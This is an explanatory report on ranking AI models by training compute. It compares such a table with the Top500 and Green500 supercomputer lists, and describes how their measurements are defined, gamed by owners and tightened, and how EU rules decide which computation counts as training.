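# Public league tables of AI training compute: accuracy, comparability and gaming

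## What a compute league table would rank, and the terms it uses

A compute league table ranks AI models, or the organisations that build them, by the amount of arithmetic used in training, known as *compute*. No government or standards body appears to publish such a table, but unofficial ones exist. The largest comes from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute whose database covers more than 3,500 models and includes training compute estimates where the institute could make them.

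Compute is attractive as a measure because it puts very different systems on one scale. No common test covers both a chatbot and a Go-playing program, but training each of them took a countable number of operations. Outsiders can often estimate that number even when a developer publishes little, and it rises with the money and chips that the developer commits. Whether it is good enough to rank by is harder to settle, and depends on how some basic terms are defined.

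### Tokens, parameters, FLOP and training runs

Software cuts a text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, before a language model processes it. The model predicts the next token by multiplying and adding long lists of numbers. Some of these numbers encode the text, and the others are the model's *parameters*, which training adjusts. Llama 2-70B, which Meta released in July 2023, has 70 billion parameters.

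One addition or multiplication of this kind is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. A total in FLOP measures an amount of work, while FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures the speed of a chip or data centre. A compute league table ranks training runs by their total FLOP. Training Llama 2-70B took roughly 8 × 10^23 FLOP (an 8 followed by 23 zeros). An NVIDIA V100, an older AI chip, has a peak speed of 125 trillion FLOP/s, according to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the institute's methods. One such chip at full speed would need about two centuries to do that training, so developers use many chips at once. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, put the capacity of the largest site at over 20 runs a month of the size that produced GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

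A *training run* is one such job from start to finish. The chips process a batch of text, measure how far the model's predictions were from the actual next tokens, adjust every parameter slightly to reduce the error, and repeat with the next batch. Epoch AI's *Records*, which documents the database's fields, uses Llama 2-70B as its example. Meta trained it on 2 trillion tokens in batches of 4 million, so its parameters were adjusted about 500,000 times. The run used roughly 1,000 chips for 72 days.

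That run was *pretraining*, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict a large body of data. *Post-training* covers all later training, including fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the developer's software rewards the model for good outputs. One product can therefore involve several training runs, as well as trial runs whose results the developer discarded.

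A simple rule links these terms. For each token, a model does about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, to make its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much again. That gives six operations per parameter per token:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For Llama 2-70B, the rule gives 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12), or 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. In a *dense* model, every parameter helps process every token. Many recent models are *mixture-of-experts* models, which process each token with only some of their parameters, called the *active* parameters. For these models, the formula should include only the active parameters.

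### Who would use a table, and what they would read into a rank

Forecasters would be less interested in the order of the entries than in how fast compute grows at the top of the table. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, the training compute of notable models has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010. Epoch AI has also projected that around 30 models will exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, and over 200 by the start of 2030. Poor data matters less for this kind of work than for ranking. If compute grows 4.4-fold a year, an estimate that is wrong by a factor of three misplaces a model by about nine months on the trend, but can move it many places in a ranking.

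A regulator would care mainly about whether a model is above or below a threshold, because the European Commission presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". That threshold is now under review. Errors near the threshold matter far more to a regulator than the order of the models well above it. When Epoch AI searched for models above 10^25 FLOP, it found 22 that it believed were below the threshold but could not confidently rule out.

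Investors would probably take a high rank as a sign that a company has money and hardware, with some reason, since Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training large models grows 2.4-fold a year and that the most advanced ones cost hundreds of millions of dollars. But a rank covers only one training run, and a company with vast computing capacity may use most of it for experiments or for serving customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents separate estimates of the total computing capacity that five leading developers use for research, training and inference (running finished models).

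The press would use a rank as a short answer to who is ahead. Judging models by compute has some basis, since for several years each major model used far more compute than the one before and was plainly better. But it has also been misleading. GPT-4.5 had the highest compute figure of the OpenAI models for which Epoch AI had given one by mid-2025. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, recounts how the model met wide disappointment in February 2025.

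### The rankings that exist

European law comes closest to an official list. *Article 52* of the EU's AI Act requires the European Commission to publish a list of general-purpose models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The article does not require the list to give compute figures or rank the models, so a company could learn that a rival's model is listed but not how large the rival's training run was.

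Anyone can download Epoch AI's database and sort it by estimated training compute. The database began as research data on long-run trends, and Epoch AI later added a collection of models defined by compute alone. Rahman, Owen and You (2024), in *Tracking large-scale AI models*, identified 81 models above 10^23 FLOP and another 86 that might exceed it but lacked confirmed details. They used compute as the criterion partly because American and European rules had begun to use compute thresholds, and they urged developers to report their figures. Epoch AI counts policymakers and journalists among the users of its data.

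The institute's list of models above 10^25 FLOP gives a fair idea of how a league table would look. It has 33 entries and runs to mid-2025. Sorted by estimate, its top eight are:

| Model | Developer | Estimated training FLOP | Epoch AI's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | xAI | 4.6 × 10^26 | High-precision |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 1.5 × 10^26 | Speculative |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 6.4 × 10^25 | Low-precision |
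| Llama 4 Behemoth | Meta | 5.2 × 10^25 (preliminary) | High-precision |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | 5.0 × 10^25 | Speculative |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google DeepMind | 5.0 × 10^25 | Low-precision |
| Llama 3.1-405B | Meta | 3.8 × 10^25 | High-precision |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 3.8 × 10^25 | Low-precision |

By September 2026, the training run for xAI's Grok 4 had become the largest known to Epoch AI, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

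The order of the models in the table is less certain than it looks. The estimates for the six models from GPT-4.5 down are within a factor of 1.7 of one another. In Epoch AI's wider database, even estimates with the highest confidence label have a 90% interval that extends a factor of three in either direction. For the other two labels, the factors are ten and about thirty. Epoch AI thought Claude Opus 4's training compute was probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and the low end of that range would put it level with Claude Sonnet 4.

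Eight of the 33 entries have no compute figure. Epoch AI included models such as OpenAI's o3 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro because their performance and their developers' resources suggested training on that scale. Across its whole database, Epoch AI lists a compute figure for only 1,429 of 3,731 models, or 38%.

Gaps like these affect a ranking of developers even more than a ranking of models. When Rahman and colleagues counted confirmed large models by organisation, Google and Meta led. Anthropic and Alibaba moved up when the count included models with unconfirmed compute. A developer could therefore rank low because it had trained few large models or because it had published little about them. The count also omits large models that a laboratory trains but does not announce.

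The other well-known list is Alan Thompson's *Models Table*, which covers more than 800 language models. It runs by date of announcement, but one of its columns holds a rating, the ALScore, that a reader can use for ranking. Thompson calls the score "quick and dirty" and defines it as

ALScore = √(parameters × tokens) ÷ 300

with both quantities in billions. By his standard, a score of 1 or more marked a powerful model in mid-2023.

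The score expresses training compute on a different scale, at least for dense models. A score of 1 means that the square root of parameters times tokens, both in billions, is 300, so their product is 90,000. A billion times a billion is 10^18, which makes the full product 9 × 10^22, and multiplying by six gives 5.4 × 10^23 FLOP. More generally, compute is about 5.4 × 10^23 FLOP times the square of the score. Llama 2-70B scores about 1.25, which converts to the 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP found above.

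ALScore ranks dense models in the same order as the six-times rule, because taking a square root preserves order, but it shrinks the gaps between them. Llama 3.1-405B took about 45 times the compute of Llama 2-70B, yet its ALScore is less than seven times as high.

The conversion fails for mixture-of-experts models because the *Models Table* counts all parameters, not only the active ones. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B has 235 billion parameters, of which 22 billion are active, so converting its ALScore into FLOP would overstate its training compute nearly elevenfold, whatever the number of tokens. Many of the table's inputs are also questionable. It lists GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 at exactly 3 trillion parameters each, which looks more like a working guess than a set of measurements.

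### Three tests for a ranking

Both lists are useful for getting a sense of scale, but a figure has to pass three tests before it can support a ranking.

Accuracy is how close each figure is to the true value. The figure for Llama 2-70B does well on this measure because Meta published so much about the model. Epoch AI's estimate from chip-hours, 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP, is within 10% of the estimate from tokens. Few models near the top of a table are documented in that much detail. How accurate the figures need to be depends on the gaps between neighbouring entries. In the table above, an error of a factor of two would have left Grok-3 in first place but could have reordered most of the rows below it.

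Two compute figures are comparable if they measure the same thing. Two developers can each report a correct number and still mislead a reader who compares them, if one counted only pretraining and the other also counted months of reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's documentation is inconsistent about what to include. One page defines the training compute field as pretraining plus fine-tuning, while another puts fine-tuning compute in a separate column. The difference is trivial for a model with little post-training, but it could decide the rank of a model with a great deal.

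The remaining test is whether the figure stays informative once people care about it. According to Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, a measure used as a target tends to stop being a good measure, because people look for the easiest way to move the number, and that often does nothing for whatever the number was supposed to indicate. A developer that wanted a higher place could keep training a model long after the extra work had stopped improving it. The reported figure would be accurate and comparable with everyone else's, but a worse guide to the model than before. A developer that wanted to stay under a legal threshold would have the opposite incentive, and might look for stages of training to leave out of the count.

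Existing data provide little evidence on this test. Most figures in the unofficial lists are outsiders' estimates compiled for research, and no developer has had much to gain from its position in them. The close match between the two estimates for Llama 2-70B is good evidence that the arithmetic was sound and that Meta was open in 2023, but it doesn't show what developers would report if a published rank brought them customers or regulation.

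## How the Top500 and Green500 measure supercomputers

The Top500 has ranked the world's supercomputers by speed every June and November since 1993. It is the closest working precedent for a compute league table, although it ranks machines by floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), while a table of AI training would rank total operations. A gigaflop/s is 10^9 operations per second, a petaflop/s is 10^15 and an exaflop/s is 10^18.

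The TOP500 list began as an exercise for a small conference in Germany, and its compilers repeated it five months later out of curiosity, according to the project's own *Highlights* (2026). Its benchmark grew out of Linpack, a software package for solving equations. TOP500's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the package's 1979 manual had an appendix of timings on 23 computers, so that users could estimate how long their own problems would take. The project adopted the benchmark because it was widely used and figures existed for almost every relevant machine.

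### From a set of equations to a rank

To enter a supercomputer, its owner first runs High Performance Linpack (HPL), a free program that solves a dense system of n linear equations in n unknowns, meaning that nearly every unknown appears in every equation. The program fills the n-by-n grid of coefficients, the *matrix*, with pseudo-random numbers, so the answer has no scientific use. Each number occupies 64 bits (eight bytes), the usual precision for scientific work.

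The machine's owner chooses the problem size, n. TOP500 advises picking the largest problem that fits in memory, with a matrix that fills about 80% of it. LineShine, at the National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen, China, led the June 2026 list. Meuer, Strohmaier and colleagues (2026), who compile the list, give LineShine's n as 37,647,359. That matrix has 1.4 × 10^15 entries and takes up about 11 petabytes.

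HPL solves the equations much as a student would on paper, by elimination. It uses the first equation to remove the first unknown from all the others, then the second equation to remove the second unknown from those that remain, and so on. (The formal name is LU factorisation with partial pivoting. Pivoting means reordering the equations along the way to avoid dividing by very small numbers.) At step k, about n − k equations remain with about n − k coefficients each, and each coefficient needs one multiplication and one subtraction. That makes 2(n − k)^2 operations for the step. Adding up all n steps gives

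operations ≈ (2/3) × n^3

TOP500's *The Linpack Benchmark* fixes this count for every entry, apart from much smaller terms. For LineShine, the count is about 3.6 × 10^22 FLOP. At the listed speed of 2.198 exaflop/s, the run would have taken about four and a half hours. El Capitan, the American machine in second place, has a listed n of 24,768,000, which implies less than a third as many operations and a run of about an hour and a half. The two scores are still comparable because each measures operations per second.

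HPL then checks the answer by putting the computed unknowns back into the original equations and comparing the remaining discrepancy with the rounding error that 64-bit arithmetic would normally produce. If the discrepancy is small enough, the program prints "PASSED". The check takes about 2n^2 operations, so for LineShine the solution takes about 12 million times as much arithmetic as the check.

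The last step is to divide the operation count by the time. SCC23's *HPL rules and validation*, a guide for a student supercomputing contest, reproduces the output of a run with n = 102,144 that took 514.92 seconds and scored 1,380 gigaflop/s. Dividing (2/3)n^3 by the time gives that score. HPL therefore calculates the score from the formula's operation count, regardless of how many operations the chips performed.

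Crediting by formula creates a loophole for methods that do less arithmetic. Strassen's method, for example, splits large matrices into blocks and does seven block multiplications where the ordinary method needs eight. An owner who used it would finish sooner and still receive credit for the full (2/3)n^3 operations, so TOP500 bans it. The rules also exclude programs that solve the equations at lower precision and then refine the answer, and programs that imitate floating-point arithmetic with integers.

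Some of these exclusions have little to do with whether the answer is correct. Matsuoka (2026), who directs the RIKEN Center for Computational Science in Japan, argues that recent AI chips can produce results with full 64-bit accuracy by using their plentiful 8-bit arithmetic. The rules would probably bar a score obtained this way. A scientist who only wanted the solution would have no reason to object to the method, but if it were allowed, scores would depend on the algorithm as well as the machine.

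Otherwise owners may replace the whole solver with their own software and tune it to the machine. An earlier version of the benchmark, with n fixed at 100, didn't allow them to change even a comment in the code. Letting n grow has kept the test usable as machines have improved. LineShine is nearly 18 million times as fast as the fastest machine of 1993, a Fujitsu system that solved 31,920 equations at 124.5 gigaflop/s, which works out to about three minutes.

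### Rmax, Rpeak and the other benchmarks

The list ranks machines by *Rmax*, the best speed each achieves on HPL. It also gives *Rpeak*, the theoretical maximum speed, calculated on paper. LineShine has 13,789,440 processor cores running at 1.55 billion cycles a second, and its listed Rpeak of 2.736 exaflop/s corresponds to 128 operations per core per cycle. Its Rmax is 80% of its Rpeak.

If the list were sorted by Rpeak, El Capitan would have stayed first, because its Rpeak of 2.821 exaflop/s is higher than LineShine's. Its Rmax is only 64% of that figure. Rpeak is also an imperfect measure because it is calculated from a processor's advertised clock rate, and some processors can temporarily run faster, as TOP500 (2026) notes beneath the June list.

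HPL is an unusually favourable test. Its arithmetic grows with the cube of n and its data only with the square, so on a large problem the chips do many operations on each number they fetch from memory. Many scientific programs do fewer operations per number fetched. The High-Performance Conjugate Gradient benchmark, HPCG, represents them by solving a system in which most coefficients are zero, and the chips spend much of their time waiting for data. LineShine reaches 22.00 petaflop/s on HPCG, 1% of its HPL speed.

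Unlike HPL, a third benchmark, HPL-MxP, lets the machine do most of the work at lower precision and then refine the answer to 64-bit accuracy. The table gives the June 2026 results for the five fastest machines and for Japan's Fugaku, which was ninth on HPL.

| System | Rmax (petaflop/s) | Rpeak (petaflop/s) | Rmax ÷ Rpeak | HPCG (petaflop/s) | HPL-MxP (petaflop/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine, China | 2,198 | 2,736 | 80% | 22.00 | 7,923 |
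| El Capitan, US | 1,809 | 2,821 | 64% | 17.41 | 16,700 |
| Frontier, US | 1,353 | 2,056 | 66% | 14.05 | 11,400 |
| Aurora, US | 1,012 | 1,980 | 51% | 5.61 | 11,600 |
| JUPITER Booster, Germany | 1,000 | 1,226 | 82% | No result | 7,922 |
| Fugaku, Japan | 442 | 537 | 82% | 16.00 | 2,000 |

Fugaku has a fifth of LineShine's speed on HPL but nearly three-quarters of its speed on HPCG. LineShine ranks first on HPL but fourth on HPL-MxP, where El Capitan is more than twice as fast. HPL-MxP is probably the most relevant of these tests for AI, because AI training relies heavily on low-precision arithmetic. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) links LineShine's modest gain from lower precision to its lack of accelerators (chips such as GPUs that specialise in bulk arithmetic). Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026) reported that experts thought the result might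 be better evidence of Beijing's wish to show self-sufficiency than of its standing in AI.

TOP500 acknowledges in its description of the HPL benchmark that "no single number ever can" reflect a system's overall performance. It publishes results from other benchmarks alongside HPL but still ranks systems by Rmax, their measured HPL performance.

The November 2026 edition, which TOP500 (2026) announced on 16 November, had the same top ten as June's. LineShine still led, with the same scores. Only 27 of the 500 systems were new, the fewest on record.

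### Missing machines and double entries

Listing on the Top500 is voluntary. Owners or manufacturers submit their systems, and TOP500 (2026) reserves the right in its call for entries to omit or remove any system without giving a reason. The project cross-checks its sources and, for a random sample of systems, asks the supplier of the data to put it in direct contact with the site. These checks may catch an inflated score, but they don't address machines whose owners never submit a score.

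China has been the most conspicuous gap in the Top500. According to TechSpot (2026), it stopped submitting its most capable systems in 2023 as relations with the United States worsened. insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025) reported that China was known to have several unlisted machines of about an exaflop/s. El Capitan's first place at that time therefore meant only that it was the fastest machine submitted. LineShine entered the list without warning in June 2026, more than 20% ahead of El Capitan, and its entry gives 2025 as the installation year.

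LineShine's submission also distorted the trend. The combined speed of all 500 systems rose from 14.99 to 18.73 exaflop/s between November 2025 and June 2026, and LineShine's score equals 59% of the increase. Much of the apparent surge in the world's supercomputing therefore came from a single centre's decision to report. No other big Chinese system followed in November. Qazinform's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine tops latest TOP500 global ranking* (2026) gives Xinhua figures of 18 systems for China and 163 for the United States, but so many Chinese machines are unreported that these counts are a poor guide to national capacity.

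The absence of company AI clusters matters even more for anyone interested in AI. The list omits most of the AI compute owned by five large American cloud and internet companies. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) quotes a TOP500 statement that these companies owned an estimated 71% of global AI compute at the end of 2025. Microsoft's Eagle, installed in 2023 and now seventh, is the only cloud company's machine in the top ten.

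Epoch AI's data fill part of this gap by covering machines whose owners have never submitted a result to the Top500. In November 2026 the institute was tracking 96 of the biggest known AI data centres, with a combined capacity equal to 15.8 million of NVIDIA's H100 chips, a common unit for AI hardware. The two largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 and OpenAI's Stargate Abilene, together accounted for about 2.1 million of those. These figures are estimates of capacity rather than benchmark scores, so they can't be placed in the Top500's ranking.

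The two sources also differ widely on growth. Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) puts the Top500's combined speed in November 2026 at 19.57 exaflop/s, up 31% in a year. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. The first figure covers installed machines and the second covers new sales, so they are not strictly comparable, but the gap is too wide for that difference to explain fully.

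AI companies have little to gain from taking part. An HPL run can occupy a whole machine for hours, and chips designed for AI often do badly on it. SoftBank's CHIE-4, which uses NVIDIA's B200 chips, is 21st on HPL with 135 petaflop/s. On HPL-MxP it is 24 times as fast and ranks seventh.

Some academic centres have stayed away as well. *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* (2025), an article in the trade publication The Next Platform, names the National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois among the institutions that boycott the list, though some of them run the test. The centre's boycott can't be complete, because its DeltaAI machine ranked 119th in June 2026.

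The list can also include too many machines. A manufacturer could fill it with systems on its own premises, so TOP500 limits their combined speed to 5% of the total for all systems the manufacturer has installed. The limit doesn't apply to copies of one design at customers' sites, however many there are. A separate rule excludes machines assembled just to run Linpack or built mainly to achieve a high rank. Systems must be able to solve a range of scientific problems and must stay in service for an extended period.

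The definition of a single system is less clear. The University of Bristol has two entries for Isambard-AI, one for each phase of its construction. Other entries cover only the part of a machine that contains GPUs. Splitting a computer this way can replace one high ranking with two lower ones, and anyone counting entries by country or manufacturer would count the computer twice. Anyone compiling a table of training compute would similarly have to decide whether a model that a developer trains in several stages or releases in several versions is one entry or several.

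Even the listed systems have missing data. *Modeling the Carbon Footprint of HPC* (2025), a study of the November 2024 list, found that some required items were missing for 300 or more of the 500 systems. Five of the top 20 systems in June 2026, including Eagle, had no power figure.

### The Green500 and the measurement of power

The same project also publishes the Green500, which ranks the Top500's machines by HPL speed per watt. LineShine draws 42.2 megawatts to reach 2.198 exaflop/s, or about 52 gigaflop/s per watt, and ranked 50th in the full June 2026 list (TOP500, 2026). KAIROS, a small machine at the University of Toulouse, ranked first with 73.3 gigaflop/s per watt, but was 445th on the Top500.

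The Green500 ranks supercomputers by the ratio of speed to power, and power is much harder to measure in a standard way. Speed comes from one run of the whole machine, but power varies during the run and between parts of the machine, and many sites don't have the meters to record all of it. *Node Variability in Large-Scale Power Measurements* (2015), by Scogland, Azose and colleagues, reported that 233 of 267 submissions to the November 2014 Green500 derived their power figures without measuring anything.

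For those who did measure, the rules defined three levels of quality. Level 3 required continuous measurement of every part of the machine that took part in the run. Level 2 required measuring only an eighth of the compute nodes (the individual computers that make up a supercomputer) and allowed estimates for other equipment. Level 1, the easiest and by far the most common, required measuring only 1/64 of the nodes for a fifth of the run's main phase, excluding the first and last tenths of that phase. The owner then scaled the result up to the whole machine.

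Level 1 relied on power staying nearly constant during a run, as it did on older machines. On Colosse, a system without GPUs, average power in the first and last fifths of a seven-hour run differed by less than 0.25%. On GPU systems, power falls during the run because the unsolved part of the matrix shrinks as elimination proceeds, eventually leaving too little work to keep the GPUs busy. L-CSC, a German GPU cluster that then led the Green500, drew 63.9 kilowatts in the first fifth of its run and 46.8 in the last.

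An owner could therefore improve a score by choosing when to measure. The team behind Japan's TSUBAME-KFC cut its reported power by 10.9% in November 2013 by measuring during a favourable interval. The same method could have raised L-CSC's reported efficiency by 23.9% a year later. Scogland and colleagues point out that the first-placed system led the third by less than 20%, so timing alone could have reordered the top of the list.

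Owners could also improve their results through their choice of which nodes to measure. Chips of the same model need slightly different amounts of power, and fans and temperature add to the variation. In a slide at a 2014 meeting on the Green500, the EE HPC Working Group (2014), which wrote the measurement rules, noted that Level 1 required measuring 1/64 of the machine and asked, "Which 64th of the machine?" Scogland and colleagues estimated that measuring too few nodes could change the result by 10–15%, on top of up to 20% from timing. An owner could pick a flattering interval or set of nodes by chance rather than in bad faith.

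The project adopted some of their proposals. The table compares the old Level 1 with the version in a release candidate of TOP500's *Energy Efficient High Performance Computing Power Measurement Methodology*.

| | Old Level 1 | Revised Level 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Time | A fifth of the main phase, within its middle 80% | The entire main phase |
| Share of machine | 1/64 of the compute nodes, or 2 kW if greater | The whole machine, or at least 40 kW, or the greatest of 2 kW, a tenth of the machine and 15 nodes |
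| Equipment | Compute nodes only | Compute nodes and the network between them |

The first change closes the timing loophole, because owners who must average power over the whole main phase can't choose which interval to measure. The equipment rule is also well designed. Owners who can't measure the network must assume it draws the maximum power its manufacturer specifies, so leaving out a measurement can only hurt their score.

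The rule on sample size is weaker than it looks for the largest machines. On LineShine, 1/64 of the power would be about 660 kilowatts, but the revised rule accepts a sample drawing 40 kilowatts, or 0.1% of the total. That can be enough statistically, because precision depends much more on the number of nodes sampled than on their share of the machine. But the sample is reliable only if the owner doesn't choose nodes for their low power consumption.

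### Why small and slow machines do well

According to TOP500, small systems do well because efficiency tends to fall slightly as a machine grows. Larger machines need more networking equipment, and their chips spend more time waiting for one another while still drawing power. JUPITER Booster uses the same technology as KAIROS and is over 300 times as fast on HPL, but it achieves 63.3 gigaflop/s per watt, 14% less than KAIROS.

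Size explains only part of the efficiency ranking. KAIROS and the next two systems, ROMEO-2025 and the Levante GPU extension, have identical architectures, and TOP500 attributes their order to size. But Levante ranks below ROMEO-2025 despite being smaller. Two other machines, Portage and rzAdams, share a design, have 129,024 cores each and run at almost equal speeds. Portage, which its manufacturer HPE runs on its own premises, is 5.5% more efficient and ranks tenth, while rzAdams ranks 19th. Differences in software, cooling, tuning or individual chips could explain the gap.

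Running a chip below its maximum speed often increases the work it does per watt too, because a higher clock rate usually needs a higher voltage, which makes power rise faster than speed. L-CSC gained 22% in efficiency by adjusting clock rates and voltages during its run. The rules allowed this, and the saving was real. The efficiency figure was misleading only when an owner adjusted the speed during the run and then measured power over the slowest part.

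The current list contains signs of such tuning. Dividing KAIROS's listed speed of 3.05 petaflop/s by its listed power of 46 kilowatts gives about 66 gigaflop/s per watt, but its official efficiency is 73.3. The same calculation for ROMEO-2025 gives about 62, against an official 70.9. For LineShine and JUPITER Booster, the calculated and official figures match exactly. The most likely explanation is that the smaller sites made a separate run for efficiency, and that the list shows the speed from one run beside the efficiency from another. If ranked by the efficiency calculated from its listed speed and power, ROMEO-2025 would fall from second place to below JUPITER Booster, which is 17th.

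Only machines on the Top500 can enter the Green500, so the Top500's entry threshold sets the Green500's minimum size. A machine needed 2.66 petaflop/s to qualify in June 2026 and 2.86 by November. KAIROS, at 3.05, will lose first place on the Green500 when the threshold passes it, even if no one builds a more efficient machine. Any table that divided a model's performance by its training compute would need a similar minimum, or very small models would probably fill the top places.

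### What carries over to AI training

A table of AI training compute could easily reuse much of the Top500's bookkeeping. HPL's (2/3)n^3 and the rule of six operations per parameter per token are both formulas for estimating work, so each needs a written list of methods for which it doesn't hold. The Top500 publishes n, Rmax, Rpeak and often power, so a reader can reconstruct LineShine's run from its entry. A compute table could likewise print parameters, tokens, chips and training time beside the total. The Green500's experience is a reason to measure a whole run and to set a cautious default for any part that the developer doesn't measure.

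A FLOP on the Top500 is a 64-bit operation, whereas AI developers mostly use 16 bits or fewer. LineShine would need about seven years at its HPL speed, or two at its HPL-MxP speed, to perform the roughly 5 × 10^26 operations that Epoch AI attributes to Grok 4. Both figures are idealised, but the gap between them shows that a FLOP total is a poor guide to machine time unless the precision is also stated.

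A league table of AI training compute has no fixed task like HPL's. Every HPL entry solves the same kind of problem by the same method, and the owner can repeat the run if someone doubts the score. MLPerf, an industry benchmark that times the training of set models, applies this approach to AI hardware, but the training runs in a compute league table each have their own model, data and aims. A developer is also unlikely to spend hundreds of millions of dollars repeating a run to confirm a number.

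A correct solution to 37 million equations is strong evidence that the machine did a known amount of work, provided that the owner followed the rules on method. A trained model can't be checked in this way, because a capable model could have come from an efficient run or from a wasteful one many times larger. Testing the model can show how well it performs, but not how many operations went into training it or which of them the developer chose to count.

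## Deciding which computation counts as training

Two people can agree on every operation that a developer's chips performed and still give different figures for a model's training compute. Take an invented model that took five blocks of computation to make:

| Block of computation | FLOP | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2 × 10^25 | 7 × 10^25 |
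| Generating synthetic training data | 1 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^25 |
| Failed runs and experiments | 1.5 × 10^25 | 9.5 × 10^25 |
| Training a larger model for it to imitate | 8 × 10^25 | 17.5 × 10^25 |

Among the top eight estimates in Epoch AI's list, the invented model would tie for fifth at 5 × 10^25, rank third at 7 × 10^25 and rank second at 17.5 × 10^25. Only the last total exceeds 10^26, the threshold for California's law on frontier models.

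The most detailed written rule is an annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines are not binding, but they set out the interpretation that the Commission enforces. The Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026. Amendments to the AI Act in July 2026 left the obligations for general-purpose models in place, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*.

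The annex defines training compute in two ways. For a model below the systemic-risk level, a developer counts only computation that contributes directly to updating the parameters. To check whether a model exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the developer counts "cumulative" compute, which as a general rule means everything that contributed to the model's capabilities. One model can therefore have two correct figures under the same guidelines. The cumulative figure applies to the large models at the top of a league table.

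### Pretraining alone, or reinforcement learning too

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, recommended counting only pretraining. They pointed out that the research linking compute to performance had measured only pretraining, and that fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute. They also thought a wider count would be impractical, because developers and their customers fine-tune the same model many times and would have to keep revising the figure.

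Training after pretraining no longer always takes a small share of compute. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, estimates that one stage of fine-tuning for Llama 3.1-405B took about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, or 1% of pretraining compute. It estimates that post-training took about 20% of the compute budget for DeepSeek-R1, which its developer trained to reason through problems at length.

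That extra training can also change a model substantially. Writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind reported that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a related model, went from 10% to 71% on a mathematics competition after 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning, which used a fifth as much compute as pretraining. In 2025 they reported that compute for such training was growing tenfold every three to five months. If a stage starts at a tenth of pretraining compute, one such increase would make the two roughly equal, so a count that excludes it could soon miss half the compute.

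A total counts operations from the two stages equally, though they may not be equally valuable. Heim and Koessler cited estimates that improvements after pretraining can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, but a total in FLOP would include only the small amount of computation behind such a gain. This is a reason to show each stage separately as well as the total, since a reader who saw only the total couldn't tell a long pretraining run from a shorter one followed by a lot of reinforcement learning.

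A rule that includes reinforcement learning must also specify which parts of it count. The model produces attempts at a task, and the developer's software then scores them and adjusts the parameters. Producing the attempts can take nearly all the computation. For AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program that learned from games against itself, Erben and colleagues give about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP for choosing each move and about 10^11 for training on it. Counting only the parameter updates would omit more than 99% of that computation.

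One proposed test counts a computation as training if it directly updates the final model's parameters, or if it creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. AlphaGo Zero's games meet this test because they were tailored to the program's ability at the time and would have been much less useful for training another model. The test is workable for a league table because developers can apply it to a new training method without waiting for someone to add that method to a list.

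Reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning, are more contentious. The European Commission lets developers leave out the compute used to train them. The article by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind writers points out that the quality of the scoring determines how much a model gains from reinforcement learning, and that building a reward model may involve generating millions of answers. But a developer may use one reward model for several products, and no one knows how to divide its compute among them.

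Heim and Koessler's practical objection still applies because developers keep training models after release. The European Commission's guidelines treat everything a developer does to a model after the start of its main pretraining run as part of the same model, so the compute figure can rise for as long as the model is in use. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers, suggests in its *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute that if several versions of one pretrained model exceed a threshold, the developer should report only the best of them in a fixed period, such as six months. A league table could avoid most of the difficulty by attaching each figure to a named version and a date.

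### Synthetic data and teacher models

Synthetic data is training material that a model has generated. The European Commission tells developers to count the operations used to generate it, including those for samples they threw away. A developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten should count the operations used to generate all 100.

Counting the rejected samples can greatly increase the reported compute. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, while training on one takes about six. If the samples are equally long and come from a model the same size as the one being trained, generating 100 samples takes 200 units of compute and training on ten of them takes 60. A developer that counted only the ten samples it used would report 20 units for generation instead of 200.

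Erben and colleagues would exclude the compute used to generate synthetic data when the data is reusable. Generating such data doesn't update the model's parameters, and any developer could train on it as they would on human-written text. They also want to avoid an artificial difference between a company that generates its own data and one that buys it, since the buyer would probably not know how many operations the seller had used. But they acknowledge that the AI Act's explanatory text lists synthetic data generation among the activities to include, which left the Commission little room to exclude it.

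Generating synthetic data can take too much compute to ignore. For Microsoft's phi-4, it took about 25% as much as pretraining, according to the Epoch AI article, although phi-4 is an extreme case. Developers also use models to filter data and to build practice environments for reinforcement learning, and it is unclear how much of that work is data generation.

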